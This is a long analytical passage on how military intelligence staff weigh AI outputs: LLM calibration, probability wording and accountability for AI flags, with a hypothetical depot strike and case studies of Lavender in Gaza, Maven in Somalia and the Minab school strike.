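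Results for newer models are more encouraging, but uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been at a particular place. Guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among Google's newest, so a force can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

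Overconfidence may be a particular problem for units that want to run a small model on their own equipment. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

One explanation, from the position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that stated confidence is just more generated text, so a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. Experiments support part of this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao,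 He and colleagues located parts of two models that inflate stated confidence in wrong answers, and improved calibration by intervening on those parts.

So the fault may be partly fixable. Another approach, *ConfTuner* (2025), trains a model with a scoring rule that rewards it for stating accurate probabilities. The good results in *ConfidenceBench* also suggest that models can sometimes state calibrated confidence in text. But all of these tests use questions with known answers, and a model that is well calibrated on quiz questions may not be calibrated on intercepted radio calls. A force would have to keep a record of its own model's answers, as it would for a detector.

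When a model summarises a report, it may be unclear what its stated confidence refers to. Suppose a report describes a "possible launcher, half hidden by branches". A model summarises this as "a launcher is present in the district" and, when asked, gives its confidence as 95 per cent. That figure may be the chance that the summary matches the report, but a reader will probably take it as the chance that a launcher is there.

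The summary also drops the word "possible". A model trained to continue text tends to produce a complete, confident-sounding paragraph, and a paragraph can be fluent without keeping every doubt from its sources. Human writers also drop caveats when they shorten a document.

The loss is worse when a summary combines several uncertain claims. Suppose that, according to three separate reports, a vehicle is likely to be a launcher, the launcher is likely to belong to a particular brigade, and the brigade is likely to be preparing to fire. If each claim has a 70 per cent probability given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. A summary that reads "a launcher of the brigade is likely preparing to fire" sounds faithful to its sources, but the combined claim is "unlikely" on both national scales. An analyst can guard against this by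 requiring the summary to keep each source's probability wording beside its claim, and by calculating the combined probability separately.

### Words or numbers

The usual objection to reporting "70 per cent" is that it suggests more precision than the evidence allows. The UK government says it uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues that even seven ranges are too many. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments, and recalls that only a tiny share used the framework in Directive 203. The article argues that analysts would use four broad ranges more often because they would be easier to use.

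The point about use deserves attention, because a scale can't protect anyone if analysts ignore it. The complaint that the directive demands accuracy to within 5 percentage points is weaker, because the directive's five middle ranges are 10 to 25 points wide. The author also suggests asking a language model for a probability and comparing it with the analysts' own. That could start a useful debate, but if the model's estimate is based on the same reports the analysts used, its agreement with theirs is not new evidence.

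People interpret words for probability differently. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed an earlier experiment on this problem, replacing a measure of agreement that they considered too harsh. The re-analysis still supported the experiment's main conclusion that the methods intelligence organisations use don't give analysts and their readers a shared meaning for these words. Mandel chaired SAS-114, whose work on verbal probabilities raised the same concern.

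In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages to express probability in two of its main product lines. According to the CIA, the experiment was partly a response to general dissatisfaction with the intelligence that the White House was getting. The agency used letters for its confidence in the source material, which kept probability and confidence separate. It later dropped the experiment, though some of its products continued to include odds or percentages.

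The objection to false precision is strongest when a number comes from an analyst's impression of a foreign leader's intentions. It is much weaker for a detector with a track record, because a figure such as 140 right out of 200 comes from counting results. The falsely precise number there is the 0.92 score on the screen. An analyst can report the word, the estimate and its basis together, as in "likely (about 70 per cent, from 200 similar cases)". This takes one line, so it could be kept when a target folder is shortened into a commander's brief.

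A numerical probability matters because the word "likely" covers a wide range. If a commander attacks 100 sites that American analysts correctly describe as "likely" launch positions, the commander can expect between 20 and 45 of them to be something else.

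## Who answers for the weight given to an AI output

A commander who attacks a site that analysts describe as a "likely" launch position has to answer for the attack. Other people have separate responsibilities for choosing the word "likely", deciding how much a software flag should count towards that judgement, and measuring how often the software is wrong.

- **Technical performance:** finding out how often the system is wrong in conditions like the present ones, and telling its users when that changes.
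- **Weight:** deciding how far the output moves the judgement in the assessment.
- **Communication:** making sure the intelligence consumer learns how uncertain the judgement is, and why.
- **Decision:** acting on the assessment, or declining to.

When governments say that a human is responsible for the results of their AI systems, they usually mean the person who makes the decision. That leaves open who is responsible for how well the system performs, how much weight its output is given, and how doubts about it are communicated. A commander can only consider the doubts included in the brief. If an analyst gave too much weight to a weak AI flag, an inquiry could hold the commander fully responsible for the strike and replace him, but the next commander would receive the same mistake from the same analysts.

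### What British decision-makers asked for

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British study, approached this problem from the reader's side. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers and senior officials, commissioned it with GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The researchers came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise, a simulated crisis that participants talk through, with 16 senior officials.

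In the election security exercise, officials read assessments that drew on outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classification system. They examined this intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that a person could follow. They trusted AI more to establish that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only grounds for high-stakes action.

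They wanted different amounts of detail, though. A minority asked about the system's training, evaluation and past use. Officials who understood the technology led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. One participant said they knew so little about AI that they "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the sixteen officials in their study may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching. The study also excluded operational and tactical decisions, so it is weak evidence about targeting cells, where a commander with ten minutes to decide may ask far fewer questions.

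Hughes and colleagues give the job of evaluating error rates and other technical measures to whoever produces the assessment. They identify this as the "intelligence function" in their summary and as the individual analyst later in the study. The difference matters because a department can employ a statistician, while an analyst on a night shift may have to judge a model alone. But a department can also accept responsibility without anyone in it having to explain a particular number.

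The study proposes that the analyst reduce error rates and details of the model's origin and training data to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. She then combines these into one rating of "statistical confidence", which helps her choose both the probability term and the wording of the confidence statement. This is quick to use, but a single rating can hide what is wrong with the model. A detector that fails only in snow could get the same middling rating as one that is mediocre everywhere, though a commander should treat them very differently when there is no snow. Using one rating for both purposes could also make probability and confidence harder to tell apart.

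Three other proposals concern the reader:

- **Standard terminology.** The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post and team that set standards for British analysts, would issue common terms for the limitations of AI outputs.
- **Layered explanation.** Every reader would get a main text that needs no technical knowledge. Those who wanted more could ask for a technical annex, and experts would offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings.
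- **A threshold for disclosure.** Analysts would not have to mention every use of AI. If software only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could clutter the page or even lead readers to give the tool too much weight. Readers do need to know when an error in the output could invalidate the assessment.

Hughes and colleagues left PHIA to set the threshold. A workable test would be to remove the AI output and see whether the probability term or the confidence rating changes. Removing any one of several outputs might change neither, even if removing them all would, so the analyst should also try removing all of them at once.

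### What has happened since

The Alan Turing Institute published the study in April 2024. In *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, a UK government news release issued the same day, the deputy prime minister promised to "carefully consider" the findings but did not commit to adopting any. Eleven months later, PHIA (2025) published its *Common Analytical Standards*, and the UK government issued guidance on explaining uncertainty the same day. Neither document mentions AI. No public PHIA guidance on AI has turned up, although internal guidance may exist.

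The general standards still cover part of the problem. Analysts should keep a fully referenced version of each assessment and record the methods they used. They should tell the reader which sources matter most to their key judgements, but they can choose whether to mention their methods. Whether they should tell the reader about an important AI output therefore depends on whether it counts as a source or a method. An analyst who treats a detector as a method could follow the standards and never tell the commander that the judgement depends on it.

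### The analyst, the tradecraft office or the integrator

The person best placed to judge how far one output should move an assessment is the all-source analyst, who has the rest of the evidence in front of her. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts cannot pass this responsibility to technical specialists, who may have a financial or reputational interest in the tools and whose training is often narrow. Ellison wants every analyst to be able to answer three sets of questions:

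1. What kinds of question can the tool address, and do they include the one the decision-maker has asked?
2. What data did its developers train it on, and how closely do the present data resemble them?
3. What does the output represent (a description, an estimate, a classification or a cause), and what are its limitations?

None of this requires programming, but analysts have interests too. An analyst who predicted an attack last week may welcome a flag that supports the prediction, and Ellison warns that people examine outputs less carefully when the outputs match their expectations.

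An analyst who answers for the weight given to an AI output may be unable to check that output. If software counts vehicles or translates documents, she can do a sample by hand and compare. If it finds a pattern across millions of records that no person could have found unaided, she has no manual answer to compare with. Ellison thinks such outputs require much more training, but the essay has not been peer reviewed and doesn't test whether trained analysts weigh outputs better. An analyst may also not know that AI was involved. McMahon (2024) points out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that software now processes much of the material before analysts see it.

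A central tradecraft office, which sets the methods and standards for analysts, could see things that no single analyst can, such as the same model misleading three agencies. Both Britain and the United States set up such arrangements after the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key British judgements had not properly reflected the limitations of the intelligence behind them. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) dates from 2005, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. In 2004 the US Congress required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to make a person or office responsible for analytic standards.

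McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, wants the official who oversees those standards to set up a permanent group to study how AI affects them. He also proposes holding a "pre-mortem" before anyone relies on an AI tool. One committee would work out how analysts might use the tool in a crisis, and a second would look for ways this use could contribute to an intelligence failure.

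However, a central office is too far from the evidence to weigh individual flags, and McMahon doesn't ask it to. He keeps the analyst accountable, and suggests adding a rule to Directive 203 that analysts who use generative AI must rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. His wording deliberately excludes the data that software processes earlier, so someone else would have to answer for a detector's error rate. Formal standards could also turn into box-ticking, and an article in The Cipher Brief argues that American tradecraft standards already risk over-correction.

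Integrators fit a system into an organisation. They include project managers, systems engineers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) describe them as working between developers, who often know little about military work, and users, who often know little about AI. The article is about decisions to go to war, but much of it also applies to targeting. An integrator can investigate a model's training data, log its inputs and outputs, and watch for updates from the supplier. These checks matter most for off-the-shelf language models, which, according to Müller and colleagues, come with practically no documentation from their developers.

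Müller and colleagues give the example of senior US officials who discussed a coming attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal in 2025 and accidentally added a journalist to the group. The encryption worked, but an official's phone had stored the wrong number. Müller and colleagues believe trained integrators would have caught the weakness. They may be right, but the officials had chosen a public app themselves, and integrators can't fix a weakness if nobody consults them. Müller and colleagues recognise that powerful users can overrule integrators or dismiss those who work as consultants, so integrators may keep quiet about faults.

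It is probably best to divide the work. Integrators should answer for technical performance, because they can measure it where the system operates. The all-source analyst who signs the assessment should be named as the person responsible for the weight given to an AI output and for the words that describe the uncertainty. The tradecraft office should set common terms, train analysts and check their work. American rules already separate some of these jobs. ODNI's *ICD 505*, a directive on AI, has each agency head designate a chief AI officer, but leaves analytic bias to Directive 203. The analyst would depend on an error rate she can't measure herself, so she needs the authority to give an output no weight if nobody can supply that rate.

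### A caveat lost across four desks

Suppose an army expects an enemy brigade to cross a river and wants to know whether a depot near the bank holds bridging equipment. Analysts put the probability at one in three. An AI system then examines a satellite image from 3 February and flags bridging equipment at the depot.

In the supplier's summer tests, the system flagged 90 per cent of depots that held bridging equipment and 10 per cent of those that did not. The army's integrators ran a smaller trial in the January snow. The system still flagged 18 of 20 depots with bridging equipment, but it also flagged 18 of 40 without it, because many long objects look alike under snow.

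An imagery analyst reports long shapes under snow that could be bridge sections. He adds that the system wrongly flagged 18 of 40 depots in the January trial.

With thirty reports to get through, the all-source analyst shortens the caveat to "software performance reduced in snow" and takes the error rates from the system's data sheet, which gives only the summer figures. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:2 to 4.5:1, so she puts the probability at 82 per cent and writes "very likely". The January figures would only have doubled the odds, giving 50 per cent, or a "roughly even chance".

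**The editing desk.** House style puts remarks about software in a technical annex, so the editor moves the comment about snow there.

A briefing officer at the commander's headquarters receives the main text without the annex. He has room for one line on a slide and writes "Bridging equipment at depot".

The commander orders a strike. The long shapes turn out to be sections of water pipe, and the strike kills a repair crew working in the yard.

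Nobody lied, and each person had an ordinary reason for each change. The integrators measured the right thing and the imagery analyst passed it on. The weight went wrong at the all-source desk. Even if the editor and the briefing officer had copied her sentence word for word, the commander would have read "very likely" when the evidence supported an even chance. But communication failed separately. If she had correctly written "roughly even chance", the slide could still have presented it as a fact. (Real caveats get lost too: an analyst's missed remark surfaced in the inquiry into the Minab strike.)

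If the all-source analyst were the named owner, she would have to sign a record stating the conditions in which someone had measured the error rate. If the record said "summer" and the image was full of snow, she would probably notice the mismatch. Staff at later desks could shorten her text, but they would need her agreement to remove or strengthen the probability. That might take the briefing officer one phone call. A deputy would have to take the call when she was off duty, so the record should name a post as well as a person.

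### What the record would carry

The record below is the one she should have signed. Its layout is invented.

| Entry | In the depot case |
|---|---|
| System version | Depot detector 4.2, the version used in the January trial |
| Input and date | One satellite image, 3 February; snow on the ground |
| Output | "Bridging equipment present" |
| Measured error rate | In snow, wrongly flagged 18 of 40 depots without bridging equipment; correctly flagged 18 of 20 with it |
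| Weight given, and why | Doubles the odds: 33 per cent without the flag, 50 per cent with it. Other long objects under snow often trigger it |
| Named owner | Duty all-source analyst, river desk, with name and deputy |
| What would change the judgement | A clear image after a thaw; a reliable report of who uses the yard |
| Words that must stay with the judgement | "Roughly even chance. One image, in snow." |

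The version and the dates are there because an error rate goes out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data drifted from the training data. A supplier's update can also change a model suddenly. If the detector was updated to version 4.3 in February, the error rate from the January trial might no longer apply.

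The record should make clear that the trial was small. With 18 wrong flags out of 40, the actual false positive rate in snow could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 60 per cent. If the other figures stay the same, the probability that the depot holds bridging equipment is between 43 and 59 per cent. That whole range is far below 82 per cent, so even a trial this small would have exposed the mistake.

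A language model's summary also needs the original wording alongside it. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. A model might summarise this as driving "evasively", but that is an interpretation, since the driver may have been lost. McMahon wants such tools to quote the source exactly, cite it, and keep facts separate from descriptions of them. The owner could then decide how much weight the interpretation deserves.

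PHIA already expects British analysts to do much of this, including keeping the evidence for and against each judgement, recording their methods and, where appropriate, identifying what would alter their uncertainty. The main additions are the measured error rate and the named owner. To keep the paperwork manageable, analysts could complete a record only for outputs that pass the removal test. The depot flag passes, because without it the judgement falls from "roughly even chance" to "unlikely" on the American scale.

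### Scapegoats, many hands and unread caveats

Analysts have good reason to distrust this arrangement. An army could make one of them the named owner, give her thirty reports and a misleading data sheet, and then blame her for the deaths of the repair crew. She didn't design the detector, write the data sheet or choose how many reports she received.

But she should answer only for what she controls, which includes using the right error rate if she has it, giving a reason for the weight and describing the uncertainty clearly. If the integrators had given her the wrong error rate for snow, the record would show that she had used it properly and that the fault was theirs. If nobody had tested the system in snow, she could write "no relevant error rate, no weight given" and leave the probability at 33 per cent. A record made before the strike protects her better than a later inquiry that relies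 on memory.

This only works if her superiors accept refusals. The pressure that Müller and colleagues describe could silence analysts as easily as integrators, so it would help to send a copy of each refusal to the tradecraft office, which is outside her chain of command. Fear of blame can also lead her to give AI outputs too little weight. If she ignores them all, she will never have to explain a false flag, but the brigade might cross the river unnoticed. Hughes and colleagues warn that neglecting AI tools could mean missing important patterns. Reviews should therefore look for good outputs that owners dismissed as well as bad ones they accepted.

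Another difficulty is what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The supplier's data sheet, the analyst's shortcut, the house style and the one-line slide all contributed to the strike on the depot, and dividing the blame into percentages would be arbitrary.

Dividing blame after a strike can be hard, but an army assigns responsibility for checking the AI output beforehand. If checking the error rate was the all-source analyst's job, she is responsible for that check regardless of how much she contributed to the strike. Assigning it only to "the intelligence function" would leave no one clearly responsible, because everyone in the department could assume that a colleague had checked.

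Chains of software are a harder case because, as Hughes and colleagues warn, errors can build up in unforeseen ways when one model works on another's output. Suppose a language model summarises the depot flags and another system uses the summaries to rank depots for attack. Each component could pass its own tests and the ranking could still be badly wrong. Whoever connected the systems should answer for the whole chain and test it on depots whose contents are already known. Until then, an analyst has no error rate for the ranking and can use it only as a suggestion of where to look.

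Commanders may also ignore a good caveat. Decision-makers are short of time, and Hughes and colleagues found that these readers are expected to take confidence ratings at face value. One participant thought a report had gone wrong if it required any skill or interpretation from the reader. Müller and colleagues cite a US military planning tool from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided its richer options.

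Layering helps because most readers don't need the version number or the origin of the training data. But the warning about snow got lost in the annex. A caveat that could change the decision has to stay beside the judgement, and in the depot case "One image, in snow" is enough. A bare label such as "AI-assisted" is much less useful. The officials in the British exercise examined AI-derived intelligence with unusual suspicion, so the label might lead a commander to discount a reliable output along with an unreliable one.

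The exercise showed what officials wanted, but it didn't compare layered reports with other kinds. An army could easily run that comparison. It could give two groups of officers the same assessment of the depot, with the caveat beside the judgement for one group and in an annex for the other, and ask both how likely they think it is that the depot holds bridging equipment. If both groups answered 80 per cent, moving the caveat would not have been enough to change their estimate.

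## What happened to the checks in Gaza, Somalia and Minab

Three cases offer some evidence of how both measures work in war: Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza, American strikes in Somalia after Project Maven arrived there, and the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Neither the Israeli nor the American government has released its full records. Much of the detail therefore comes from officers and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

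### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI systems that proposed people as targets. They told him that Lavender used mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

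The rating at which a person became a target varied. One source said they attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets, because superiors kept asking for more. The definition of a Hamas operative also changed, and when it was broad, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

By the officers' account, army staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, a false discovery rate of about 10 per cent. The army then approved wide use of the lists.

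A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrong targets, and that rate applied only to the threshold and definition in use when staff drew the sample. Each time someone lowered the threshold, the share of wrong targets probably rose, and the officers didn't describe anyone measuring it again. Staff also checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader category than people the army may lawfully attack. One officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had trained it partly on data about employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they could have counted a ministry clerk as a correct identification.

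The officers said that after the sample, a person checked each target once, for about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could catch an error only if the software had marked a woman. If women made up 5 per cent of the people wrongly marked (an invented figure), the reviewers could have caught at most 5 per cent of the errors.

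The officers said that the army also estimated civilian deaths, and allowed 15 or 20 for each junior militant. They said that software estimated how many people were in a house from its number of pre-war residents and the share of the neighbourhood that had since left, and that nobody had to check who was inside that night.

Other checks were missing. Officers did not have to read the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. A second program alerted them when a man's phone reached his home, but hours could pass before the bomb fell, and sometimes he had left by then. To save time, the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior targets, so it often didn't know whether it had killed the intended man, and it lost the evidence needed to correct the 10 per cent figure.

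Staff shortages don't fully explain this. Ten-minute checks on all 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, or about ten days' work for 50 people on 12-hour shifts. Ten minutes may be far too little to establish what someone does for an armed group, but it is 30 times as long as the reported review.

Israel disputes the account. The army said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports that reviews lasted seconds.

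Both accounts may be partly true, because the army described its directives and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. But the two sides also contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people at all, and no outsider has seen the logs that would settle that question.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

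The checks used in Gaza have been described in detail, but there is no independent count of the errors they let through. Errors have been counted for Somalia, but very little information is available about the checks used there.

Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) presented the analysis for Airwars on 18 November, and The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) reported it the same day. The first three rows below are Airwars' figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

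| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Of the 54 additional civilian deaths, 35 come from the larger number of strikes and 19 from a higher average toll per strike. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

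The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence than it looks. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five). If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The data support this, which matters because greater precision is one of the main arguments for these systems. The data do not show that AI increased harm either, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let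 less senior commanders approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more.

Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths without any AI detections. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to Maven. The "before" period is also not a clean baseline, because the looser rules were already in force during its last months.

Maven may also have contributed to the rise in strikes, alongside the new rules. Its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. Looser rules and faster detection may also have reinforced each other, because a detection is more likely to lead to a strike when the standard for approval is lower.

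A better comparison would set strikes that used AI against strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could make it, but it rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not always know. A senior US official said AI had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, in which a 20-year-old student died. US Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI was used, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

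The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that US Africa Command had admitted to two civilian deaths in Somalia by early 2020, while Airwars counted between 71 and 139 since 2007. Airwars' own totals depend on how strictly it grades the evidence. Its *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 deaths in incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported, and 244 to 407 in all alleged incidents. The two minimums in the new study add up to 104 deaths in just four years, more than the minimum of 91 in the stricter range, so the study probably includes some incidents with weaker sourcing. This would not distort the comparison between the two periods if sources were equally weak in both, but if local reporting improved over the four years, part of the rise may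 reflect better recording of deaths.

The evidence about the checks themselves is fragmentary. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. The first Maven models were right less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. The Intercept doesn't apply these figures to Somalia, where developers had collected the first training footage.

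A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken strike. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the mistake was in deciding who was inside the vehicle, and rechecking Maven's correct detection would not have exposed it.

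### A school in a naval base's file

Far more is known about Minab, though mostly from anonymous officials. On the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. The building had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had been walled off from the base, with its own entrance, since 2016, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report on the Pentagon's preliminary findings. The coordinates were based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

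Counts of the dead vary. In July, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times gave an estimated death toll of nearly 200, including 120 children. By October, Bloomberg's *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News, quotes a count by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who has filed articles of impeachment against the defence secretary. He cited at least 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents who were trying to get their children out.

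ARY News gives by far the highest number of children, 168 pupils in addition to 14 teachers. But *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, in the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, gives a total of 168, including about 120 pupils, so ARY News may have mistaken the total for the number of pupils. The total is probably between 150 and 200.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets noticed that the site had changed. People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the analyst recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official targeting database, and no commander received the note. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database.

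That database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Both are now in use, but the change is years behind schedule, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. According to the same doctrine, no single system connects the many that targeting staff use.

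According to the doctrine, MIDB is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. The lists are supposed to check each other, but both depend on the same database entries. If an entry records a school as a naval facility, the school will be on the target list and missing from the no-strike list. A planner who checks the building against both lists will find that they agree because they share the error, as two reviewers using the same out-of-date database would.

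Old imagery was only part of the problem. Targeting officials were using pictures that hadn't been updated for seven years, according to the New York Times. Those pictures would date from 2019, three years after the wall went up, so they should have shown the wall and a second entrance. The analyst's remark suggests that a careful person could see the change. Someone who only wanted to confirm that the buildings in the file were still standing would have had no reason to think about the wall.

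Keeping such a database current takes a lot of work, but the United States has done it before. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old target records with new imagery and other sources. Updating the critical ones took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, staff worked double shifts and weekends to update records on places such as Syria, where some of the data were 10 or 20 years old. It isn't public whether anyone attempted the same for Iran.

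The government therefore had clear warnings that its records could be badly out of date, but that doesn't establish that a commander received one about this building. According to Kayhan, a UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States knew of a significant risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. But Bloomberg's sources said the analyst's remark never reached commanders.

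### The last reviews before the strike

Doctrine makes vetting optional, but Central Command did vet targets before the war. Vetting officials review any disagreement over what a target is and any new imagery. For Minab, the disagreement was recorded in a tool that wasn't connected to the database, so officials who relied on the database would have seen no disagreement. How they vetted this target is not public.

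A fixed base is a deliberate target, and human reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes this practice, drawing on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The weakness of this procedure is that reviewers request the tool best suited to finding a change only after they suspect one.

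A Central Command team responsible for reducing harm to civilians might also have looked at the site. According to Mehr News, relaying Bloomberg, the team had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review Minab before the attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, reports more generally that officials blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff.

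The same officials blamed the pace. The administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. A ten-minute independent check on each of the 1,000 or so targets struck on the first day would have taken about 167 hours. Working 12-hour shifts, the old team of ten could have done that in less than two days, while one person would have needed two weeks.

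Pace is still a poor excuse for failing to check this target, which was not going to move. The Minab compound had probably been on a target list for years, and the school had stood behind its own wall for almost ten years. Staff could have checked the compound in any quiet month since 2016, so the rush removed only the last of many opportunities to catch the error.

A final sensor check might not have helped either, because the building at the coordinates matched the one in the file. To notice the mistake, the reviewer would have had to see children in the yard or ask why a naval base had a separate entrance from the street.

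### What part AI played

In the days after the strike, many critics assumed that AI had picked the school. Albergotti's sources rejected this in March. They blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists long before a war. They said the military was then using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this target was known and stationary.

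Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can take in more information than people can and even an internet search might have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

Six months later, however, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, which the staff expected to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

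These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Albergotti's sources explained where the error came from, and Bloomberg's also explained why nobody caught it. No public report has established that software proposed the school as a target. If the officials are right, AI's role was that it gave no warning and people took that as reassurance, which is also a form of automation bias.

Software can only detect that a record is out of date if it has something newer to compare it with and somebody has set it up to make the comparison. An officer who sees a target on a screen fed by as many data sources as Maven's could reasonably make the mistake of assuming that the system had compared them. Maven's sources on Minab are not public. Albergotti's internet search would have helped because it covers more than the military's own records, and a search confined to MIDB would have returned a naval facility.

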